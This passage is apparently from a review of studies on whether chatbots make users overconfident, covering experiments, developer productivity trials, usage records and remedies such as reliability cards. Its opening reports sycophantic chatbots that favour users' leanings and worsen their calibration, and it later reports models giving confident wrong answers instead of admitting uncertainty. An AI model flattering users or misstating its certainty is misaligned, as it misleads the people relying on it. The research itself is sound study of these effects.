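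The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, and the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with decisions made alone. The team had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. The gap probably shrank because the other 38% of considerations included points people had overlooked, which influenced them more than hearing their own reasons repeated.

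On the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14. These similar numbers don't mean that accuracy and confidence rose equally, because the two scales measure different things. Participants stated how certain they were that the best answer lay within a narrow range around their own, so calibration on these tasks could be tested directly by counting how often it did.

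The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less and raised certainty more, though the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that sycophancy itself worsens calibration, since the two chatbots differed only in their instructions. The more sycophantic chatbot also left the gap between people with opposing leanings about as wide as it was without AI. As in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided arguments mattered more than flattery.

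Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' findings about what users want. But Rathje and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disagreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic one with an extreme one. People may like some agreement but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, which fits the pair's own finding that an ordinary chatbot doesn't push people towards extremes.

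The results were less reassuring when Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a number puzzle. Even an unmodified chatbot mostly made people surer of a wrong rule. The difference may come from what people needed from the chatbot. Any relevant fact helps someone estimate a tax bill, but someone testing a rule needs an example that could prove it wrong, and an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to offer one.

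### What happens when the AI is usually right?

The chatbots in these experiments made far more mistakes than people normally encounter. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' chatbot was nearly always wrong. In Oumi's test, Google's AI Overviews were wrong on about 9% of factual searches. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had 76% confidence, which was far too high for those six questions but would be too low for a typical factual question if the AI were right 91% of the time.

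Newer models do better even on the film questions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were often right when the team tried them, but all three got the question about a character's vehicle wrong, and none answered that it didn't know. GPT-5.5 answered that it was a scooter, Gemini that the character had no car of her own, and Claude named the wrong model of Toyota. Users still get no warning of such mistakes, but they see them less often.

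As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, that may be reasonable. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the same ten-cent payments apply, someone who always follows it earns an average of 8 cents per question. Someone who says "I don't know" to 44% of the questions, the rate without AI in the second experiment, and follows the AI on the rest earns about 4.5 cents.

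A more informative experiment would use an AI that is right about most questions and wrong about a few that people could recognise as risky, such as those about obscure visual details. Whether people say "I don't know" to the right questions would then matter more than how often they say it. Someone who trusted the AI on the capital of France but said "I don't know" about the colour of a cartoon turtle would be showing good judgment, even if they said it only once in twenty questions.

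## Evidence from real use: field trials, usage records and surveys

In most laboratory experiments, people answer questions that someone else chose and never find out which answers were wrong. At work they know more about the subject, their mistakes have consequences, and some mistakes are obvious, as when a program crashes. If consequences and feedback are enough to correct people's trust in AI, overconfidence should fade with ordinary use.

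### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They submitted 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

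Before each task was assigned, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to save 24% of the time. After the study, they estimated that it had saved 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers' final estimate would be wrong by 22 points.

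The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down, even though they had recorded their own hours, because they couldn't see how long a task would have taken without it. Each of them did about 15 tasks of very different lengths and never did the same task both with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. The students in Turkey who didn't realise that a chatbot had reduced what they learned similarly couldn't see how much they would have learned without it.

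Using AI doesn't seem to have caused the developers' mistake. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The economics experts expected AI to save 39% of the time, and the machine learning experts expected 38%. The developers' estimates were closer to the actual result than the experts' were, and slightly closer after the trial than before it.

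This is also a misjudgment of productivity, which is different from poor calibration about what one knows. Nobody asked the developers how likely each piece of code was to be right, and they may have judged that well. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without it.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI saved the returning developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both estimates are compatible with no saving.

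METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study missed the people who expected the most from it. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

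TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. So the developers may have had some idea of where AI would help.

There are signs of much larger gains since then. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, but says this is a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with.

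If the original developers still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, they might now be about right without having learned anything. But beliefs seem to have risen too. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, a saving of two-thirds of their time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI, so it would be unfair to compare their estimates with the 18%.

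Some very high estimates of speed gains may also be honest but include tasks that people would not have done without AI. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days might report a huge gain in speed, even though they would never have built it without AI. When METR asked about the value of people's work instead, the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

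That trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people, so it is unclear whether developers still overrate AI's help.

### Executives and a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), published in *Harvard Business Review*, comes closer to measuring confidence. In the exercise, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what it would be a month later. They were then randomly assigned either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards they all forecast again.

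The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts turned out more accurate.

Three hundred people provide good evidence of how ChatGPT changed forecasts, but they all forecast Nvidia's share price for the same day, so there is only one outcome to judge those forecasts against. If the shares had soared that month, the same revisions would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. LLM assistants improved accuracy in the laboratory forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which used six questions.

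The evidence of overconfidence is weaker still. The researchers counted forecasts with decimals, assuming that someone who predicts $142.50 is surer than someone who predicts $140, and didn't ask people how sure they were. ChatGPT users gave more forecasts with decimals after consulting it, and the discussion groups gave fewer after talking. But a person might copy a precise figure from a chatbot without becoming more confident.

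ChatGPT's advice may also have been biased. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM forecasts extrapolate too much from recent price trends and are too optimistic. The version of ChatGPT in the exercise had no current market data, and Nvidia's price had been rising. Executives could have ended up with worse forecasts even if they gave the advice no more weight than a colleague's opinion.

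A better test would ask for a range. The 2024 version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* cites surveys in which executives, without any AI, gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. Only 36% of the ranges did. GPT-4's ranges for individual stocks were also too narrow, but by much less. The two tests differ, but an executive who copied GPT-4's range might be better calibrated than one who relied on instinct.

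The exercise also had no group whose members reconsidered alone. Discussion can itself change people's judgments, because peers bring up different views and people don't want to look naive in front of them. The results are clearer evidence for talking to colleagues about a soaring share price than for the claim that ChatGPT makes people overconfident.

### Who opens the sources?

Browsing records avoid the artificial setting. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary,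 compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Summaries appear more often on some kinds of searches, especially long ones and questions, which might need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted for this and for differences between users, and the gaps remained, but they make no causal claim. They also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so they will have misclassified some of the pages people saw in March.

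A newer experiment provides causal evidence. Agarwal (2026) used a browser extension to remove Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group of users. According to ProMarket, more than 1,000 people took part for two weeks in early 2026. When a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches without a click rose by 34.5%, but people searched just as often. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to another public website.

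Chatbot users check references a little more, at least when researchers are observing them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Participants were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

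None of these records show what people believed. Someone who reads a summary and closes the browser may be certain of the answer, or may doubt it and not care. Skipping the sources is also often sensible. Oumi found that AI Overviews were 91% accurate. At that rate, even a check that catches every error is worthwhile only if an uncaught mistake would be more than about 11 times as bad as the trouble of checking, as it would be for a drug dose but not for an actor's age. Researchers would need to sort the searches by what was at stake to find out whether people distinguish between these cases.

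The lost clicks may matter more because they keep people from learning about the AI. Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance on an AI changes little with repetition unless they see its mistakes. Someone who never opens a source will seldom see a mistake, and could keep trusting summaries to the same degree for months, whether or not that trust is warranted.

Anthropic has looked for signs that users check Claude's work. It analysed nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude from January 2026, and in 12.3% of them Claude had produced a finished item such as a document or a piece of code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that users gave clearer instructions in these conversations than in the others, and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point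 out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

That would fit the idea that people check polished work less, but Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* warns that the data only show a correlation. People who ask for code differ from people who ask for advice, and they can test code by running it, which leaves no trace in the conversation.

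### What people report

Surveys can capture beliefs that click records miss, but they rely on people's own descriptions. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with AI. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, such as checking its output against other sources, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

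We would expect this pattern if trust in AI replaced checking, but perfectly calibrated people would also check less when an AI is good at a task. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the output was right. They note that someone who uses AI text unedited may have thought hard before deciding not to change it. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, though the result doesn't reflect well on such tools.

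People also misreport how much they check. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything an LLM told them, but they accepted its summaries uncritically. If others do the same, surveys overstate how carefully users check. Even so, 35.5% of the 1,500 US and British users in F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. F-Secure sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about what they do online.

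TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reports on an August 2026 survey from Use.AI that seems at first to support the claim about calibration. Of 15,428 adults, 64% felt more confident challenging professionals, such as doctors and teachers, after checking their advice with AI. Among people aged 18 to 34, 70% were more comfortable asking challenging questions, compared with 49% of those over 45. Use.AI's chief executive commented that "AI has democratized confidence faster than it has democratised knowledge".

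The survey measured only confidence, and nobody checked whether the patients' challenges were correct. A patient who questions a prescription after asking a chatbot may have caught a real mistake. Use.AI also has an interest in the result. One of its press releases, *People turn to AI instead of others for everyday advice*, describes its product as a "universal AI assistant", and a survey in which people treat AI as a rival to their doctor makes that product look important.

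Cooperative Agency's *People are turning to chatbots instead of professional help*, another release about Use.AI's research, reports that 63% of respondents understood that AI makes mistakes but only 28% regularly checked its advice before acting on it. The two answers are compatible, since much of the advice may not have been worth checking.

Surveys also ask about several kinds of confidence that are easy to confuse. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) covers a poll of 2,037 US workers for the software company WalkMe, in which 90% felt confident using AI. This doesn't necessarily mean they trust its answers, since someone can be confident using a chatbot because they know its weaknesses.

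University polls give little sign that general trust in AI rises with use. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which the share of US adults who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while trust stayed flat. Katherine Ognyanova, who worked on a similar survey, says in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". But people who tell a pollster they distrust AI in general may still believe a particular answer, as many participants in the laboratory experiments did.

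### Calibration over months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following users' calibration over time. The researchers surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times in six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Each survey included four mathematical problems, which participants could choose to solve with ChatGPT. Those who used it also said whether they thought the solution was correct.

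| | Thought it correct | Were correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problem, first survey | 63.6% | 50.0% | 13.6 points |
| Hardest problem, second survey | 81.3% | 46.7% | 34.6 points |
| Hardest problem, third survey | 93.8% | 47.8% | 46.0 points |
| Second-hardest problem, first survey | 92.9% | 65.0% | 27.9 points |
| Second-hardest problem, second survey | 78.9% | 55.0% | 23.9 points |
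| Second-hardest problem, third survey | 88.2% | 66.7% | 21.5 points |

These results are mixed evidence that overconfidence grows with use. On the hardest problem, confidence rose sharply while accuracy did not change, but on the second-hardest problem the gap between them narrowed slightly.

The gaps are also unreliable because the two columns describe different groups. Hümmer and colleagues asked only ChatGPT users whether they thought the solution was correct, but counted right answers from everyone. If ChatGPT users did better than the rest, they were less overconfident than the table indicates. The percentages for the hardest problem fit 7 confident people out of 11 in the first survey and 15 out of 16 in the last. Chance could explain a difference of that size. Participants also joined and left between surveys, and there was no comparison group without AI. The paper gives conflicting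 figures for accuracy on the hardest problem in the last survey, 13.0% in one place and 11 right answers out of 23 in another.

Hümmer and colleagues call their work a pilot study and make no causal claim. It shows that repeated measurement is practical, and a company could do it better with records it already keeps. Many software teams log which changes they later have to undo. When submitting each change, developers could estimate how likely it was not to be undone, and the team could randomly decide when they could use AI. After a few months, the team could compare these estimates with the outcomes and see whether they matched more closely as results came in. Judging by METR's second experiment, the hardest part would be finding developers willing to work without AI for that long.

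## Trials of remedies

Trials of remedies also test the proposed causes of overconfidence, because if changing one feature of a chatbot makes its users better calibrated, that feature probably affects how sure they feel. Telling people how accurate the AI is should be enough if they only overrate it, while making them wait or think should help if answers coming too easily makes them overconfident.

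Trials of remedies give only indirect evidence about what causes overconfidence. A warning could offset overconfidence that came from fluent writing without changing the writing. A remedy based on a correct theory can also fail because it was too weak or because people ignored it.

### Reliability cards and contrasting replies

*Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) compares remedies most directly. Robin Welsch's group, which also worked on the law school logic experiments, collected 30 possible remedies from 11 experts and sorted them by when they act, whose competence the user is judging, and where the cue comes from. The researchers then tested four of them on 917 people, who each solved 12 planning and organising problems with one version of an LLM assistant. One version showed a reliability card for each task, another gave contrasting replies, a third had pause points, and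 a fourth asked people to reflect after each problem. A fifth group of participants used the ordinary assistant.

The cards and the contrasting replies reduced overconfidence and made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Welsch reports no such benefit for pauses or reflection. None of the remedies clearly improved performance on the problems, though the experiment could have missed a modest gain. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 183 people. A standard comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but would usually miss a difference half as large.

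The cards and contrasting replies also improved discrimination when Welsch pooled all the answers, but did not clearly improve it when Welsch compared different people's answers to the same problem. The most likely reason is that these remedies helped people recognize which problems were risky, but not whether their own answers to those problems were right.

Suppose people using an assistant get easy problems right 90% of the time and hard ones 40%. With the ordinary assistant, they are 80% sure of every answer. They then read on a card how often the assistant is right about each kind of problem, and use that figure as their confidence.

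| | Ordinary assistant | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, easy problem | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy, hard problem | 40% | 40% |
| Confidence, easy problem | 80% | 90% |
| Confidence, hard problem | 80% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 0 points |
| AUC, all answers pooled | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| AUC, within each problem | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pooled AUC rises because most of the right answers are now high-confidence answers to the easy problem, and most of the wrong ones are low-confidence answers to the hard problem. But everyone who attempted the hard problem is 40% sure, so confidence can't separate those who solved it from those who didn't. Accuracy doesn't change. This invented case reproduces the whole pattern of Welsch's results.

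Knowing which problems are risky is still useful. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that checking an answer takes one unit of effort and an uncaught mistake adds six. Without the card, people see a 20% risk on every problem and check every answer, which takes 1 unit per problem. With it, they check only the hard problem, and the average effort falls to 0.8 units.

To improve discrimination within a problem, people would need a cue that differs between those who are right and those who are wrong. Contrasting replies could provide one if people with wrong answers found the opposing reply more convincing than people with right answers did. Welsch didn't find this on average, but it could still occur on some problems.

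### Numbers and words that express doubt

A card shows people how well the assistant does on a type of task. Other remedies show its confidence in a particular answer, which people seem to find hard to interpret. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed 8 people, surveyed 1,000, and ran an experiment with 5,151 on AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Showing the AI's confidence or its sources changed people's first impressions of an answer, but people interpreted the confidence in many different ways. One reader might take "70%" to mean that seven in ten such answers are right, while another might see it as a poor grade.

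The indicators stopped having an effect once people learned whether the answer was correct. This makes sense for that answer, because someone who knows it is wrong no longer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. But a designer might have hoped that people would think better of an AI that had indicated uncertainty before making a mistake. With medical questions, people were sceptical whichever indicator they saw.

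An indicator that lowered trust in every answer would change first impressions without necessarily improving calibration. A useful remedy helps people catch more mistakes without rejecting more good answers. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch that seemed at first to show a large gain in catching mistakes. People who saw a fluent explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw only the model's estimate of its chance of being right caught 37.5%. The researchers first published this as "The Persuasion Paradox", but their retitled revision of August 2026 reports that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested weren't statistically significant (p = 0.055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance would still produce differences this large about one time in 18. The result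 suggests that showing only the estimate may help people catch more errors than showing an explanation, but it doesn't establish this.

Showing people a model's confidence as a number can improve or worsen their calibration, depending on how reliable that number is. Sun and colleagues found that people became more overconfident when they saw the models' stated confidence, because it was far too high. A researcher speaking at UC Irvine (2025) described an experiment in which people made better decisions with an AI whose confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

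*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to an LLM's advice on two difficult tasks. One highlighted uncertainty, and another left people to work out the final answer from the advice. The changes made people rely less on bad advice, but also less on good advice. Those who had to work out the answer were especially likely to ignore the advice altogether, whereas those who saw the highlighting moved towards it without fully adopting it.

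Steyvers and colleagues got a more encouraging result with reworded explanations, but it came only from cases where the wording matched the model's probability. In a real product, some good answers will come with warnings.

Showing more of the model's reasoning doesn't seem to improve people's calibration. Tankelevitch, Kosch and Welsch (2026) gave 559 people ten problems like those in the law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some read its full reasoning before the answer appeared, and some saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. Neither form of reasoning restored calibration. The results fit the idea that people treat fluent reasoning as a sign that the answer is right.

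A separate checking tool might do better, because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's statements about itself. In the Penn State research on conversational chatbots, people could use a verification website, and McVerry reports that such tools can make people more sceptical of what an AI tells them. Scepticism helped there because the information was false, but people using such a site might also doubt true answers.

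### When the AI's logic differs from the expert's

Explanations have improved calibration in at least one setting, but the AI was a prediction system rather than a chatbot, and it didn't explain individual answers. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with such systems, which estimate a number or an outcome from a fixed set of facts. In the first, 149 German real estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the true price. The agents could let the AI predict the price of any apartment for them, but had to decide before seeing its prediction.

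Half of the experiment's design varied what the agents learned about the AI beforehand. A randomly chosen group saw three worked examples and charts of each feature's average effect on the AI's price estimates. The others saw only the examples. Both groups then estimated how often their own predictions would be right.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to be right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
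| Were right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from lower confidence, and chance could easily explain the small rise in accuracy. When people are right so rarely, almost anything that lowers their confidence will improve their calibration, so the result needs support from other evidence.

The explanation didn't significantly change the agents' estimates of the AI's accuracy (63.8% without it and 68.7% with it), so they hadn't simply concluded that pricing apartments was hard for everyone. It also lowered the agents' confidence mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, an agent who had never given much weight to a building's age might see from the charts that the AI did, and begin to doubt their own method. The second experiment tested the idea with 200 finance and insurance professionals, who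 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The explanations led them to delegate more often and more effectively.

This is close to Koch's prediction about explanations that show users where their reasoning differs from the AI's. It also resembles Koriat and colleagues' finding about listing reasons against one's own answer, because the charts in effect gave the agents such reasons.

The experts' confidence was about what they could do alone, before they had seen any of the AI's predictions. Someone reading a chatbot's argument for an answer usually has no view of their own for it to contradict. For the same remedy to work with a chatbot, people would probably have to commit to an answer, or at least a method, before reading the reply.

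Disagreement can also lower confidence without any explanation. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which a computer recommendation contradicted people's judgments. People became less confident when the advice appeared to come from an AI, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it and kept their own answer. Lower confidence improves their calibration only if they were overconfident before.

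### Making people do more of the work

Many proposed remedies aim to make users put in some of the effort that a chatbot saves them. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three alternatives. In *future-self explanations*, the chatbot asks the user to explain its answer in their own words and corrects any misunderstanding. In *contrastive learning*, it presents counterarguments and plausible wrong answers. With *guided hints*, it leads the user through a problem in small steps and holds back the solution.

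The researchers randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of the four versions. Each person spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but had the lowest scores on both tasks, with 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36 for the concept. If we convert the ratings and concept scores to a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary chatbot's users rated themselves at 91 and scored 63, a gap of 28 points, while the explainers rated themselves at 83 and scored 79, a gap of 4.

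That comparison is rough, because a person who rates their understanding at 4 out of 5 isn't predicting a mark. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from higher marks rather than lower self-ratings, and chance could explain the difference in marks after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The only clear improvement in learning was on the puzzle, where people with guided hints scored about 45% higher than users of the ordinary chatbot.

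The versions differed in more than the feature each was named for. The ordinary chatbot gave one long, comprehensive answer, while the others kept to a paragraph or two and also offered quizzes and summaries. The shorter answers or the quizzes could have produced part of the benefit. The study had about 21 people per version and no group without AI, so it is better evidence that a chatbot's design affects learning than that any particular design cures overconfidence.

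Delaying the AI's help is a simpler way to make people try for themselves. In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (2026), a psychology dissertation, students watched a statistics lecture and then practised with AI throughout, with AI only after a delay, or without AI. The delay didn't significantly improve learning. AI users also didn't show the expected overconfidence, so the experiment couldn't test whether a delay would reduce it. The result is therefore weak evidence against *Harder Than You Think*, which linked delayed help to better calibration.

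Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, left the AI unrestricted and told some people how they were using it. Their 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test without AI. All but a no-AI group practised with an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their skills, and were prompted to reflect on their understanding. Some earned more points for relying less on the AI: a correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

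The messages cut the odds that a person would request a complete answer by 53% and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by 51%, while the points made no detectable difference. If people would otherwise have requested complete answers 40% of the time and got 60% of the test right, the messages would change those figures to about 24% and 69%.

The messages taught people more arithmetic, but had no significant effect on how well they predicted their test scores or on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Welsch's cards made people better calibrated without clearly improving their work, so a school that wants to improve both learning and calibration may need two remedies.

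### Which causes the results favour

The remedies that most clearly reduced overconfidence told people how reliable the assistant was on a task or showed them another answer or method, which was information they lacked. Pauses and reflection, which gave people only time, reduced overconfidence less clearly. These results favour two of the proposed causes, overrating the AI and not seeing disagreement, over the idea that people are overconfident mainly because the answer came too quickly.

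It also fits the yes-or-no experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which most of the added overconfidence came from people trusting the models' bad answers as much as their good ones. A card for each task addresses that mistake directly, whereas a general notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not, because it appears beside every answer, however reliable the model is on that question.

Fluency probably contributes to poor calibration too. People who read a model's reasoning were no better calibrated than those who saw only its answer, so having more to evaluate doesn't by itself improve calibration. But none of these trials varied the style of the prose while keeping the reasoning the same.

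The evidence on remedies for lost effort is harder to interpret. In one small study, explaining an answer back to the chatbot seemed to bring people's self-ratings closer to their marks, but the groups differed in several ways. A pause may fail because people spend it waiting rather than thinking. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy partly restored their willingness to say "I don't know", but that doesn't show whether they got better at judging the AI's advice.

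### What the remedies cost

Some remedies depend on users making an extra effort. In the study by Eleftheriou and colleagues, users of the contrastive version saw about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered about 0.8 of them. The typical user of guided hints never pressed the hint or solution button, and some people in the future-self group mistook the request to explain for part of the chatbot's answer. Making these steps compulsory also has drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and other research on users who get around the restrictions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that favour guiding questions over answers, but a student can usually get the answer in an ordinary chat.

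The extra effort may burden users less than designers fear. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.65), although Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the future-self version as demanding. People using that version also finished learning the concept faster than users of the ordinary chatbot.

A more serious problem is that people may distrust right answers. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time if they always follow an AI. If a vague warning makes them use their own answer on one question in five, regardless of whether the AI is right, their accuracy drops to 72%. They may be better calibrated, but they lose some of the accuracy they gained from the AI. Experts can be affected in a similar way. An earlier summary of the real estate and loan experiments, also called *Knowing (not) to know*, warns that explanations may lower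 people's confidence even when they are performing well.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their chatbots sounding confident. All three changes tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* made people find the advice less helpful, and highlighting uncertainty also made them think it less accurate. Another talk at UC Irvine started from the problem that people turn off an assistant they find annoying, and then it can't help them. Eleftheriou and colleagues warn that people may abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable, though they detected no difference in trust or satisfaction between the versions they tested. Each person used the tool for a single session, so the study can't show who would have come back.

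These incentives are weaker where the customer is held responsible for mistakes. A law firm, for example, has reason to pay for a tool that flags citations that may be false. But the remedy with the best evidence, a reliability card for each task, requires someone to measure how often the AI is right on that task, update the figure whenever the model changes, and show users where the product is weak.
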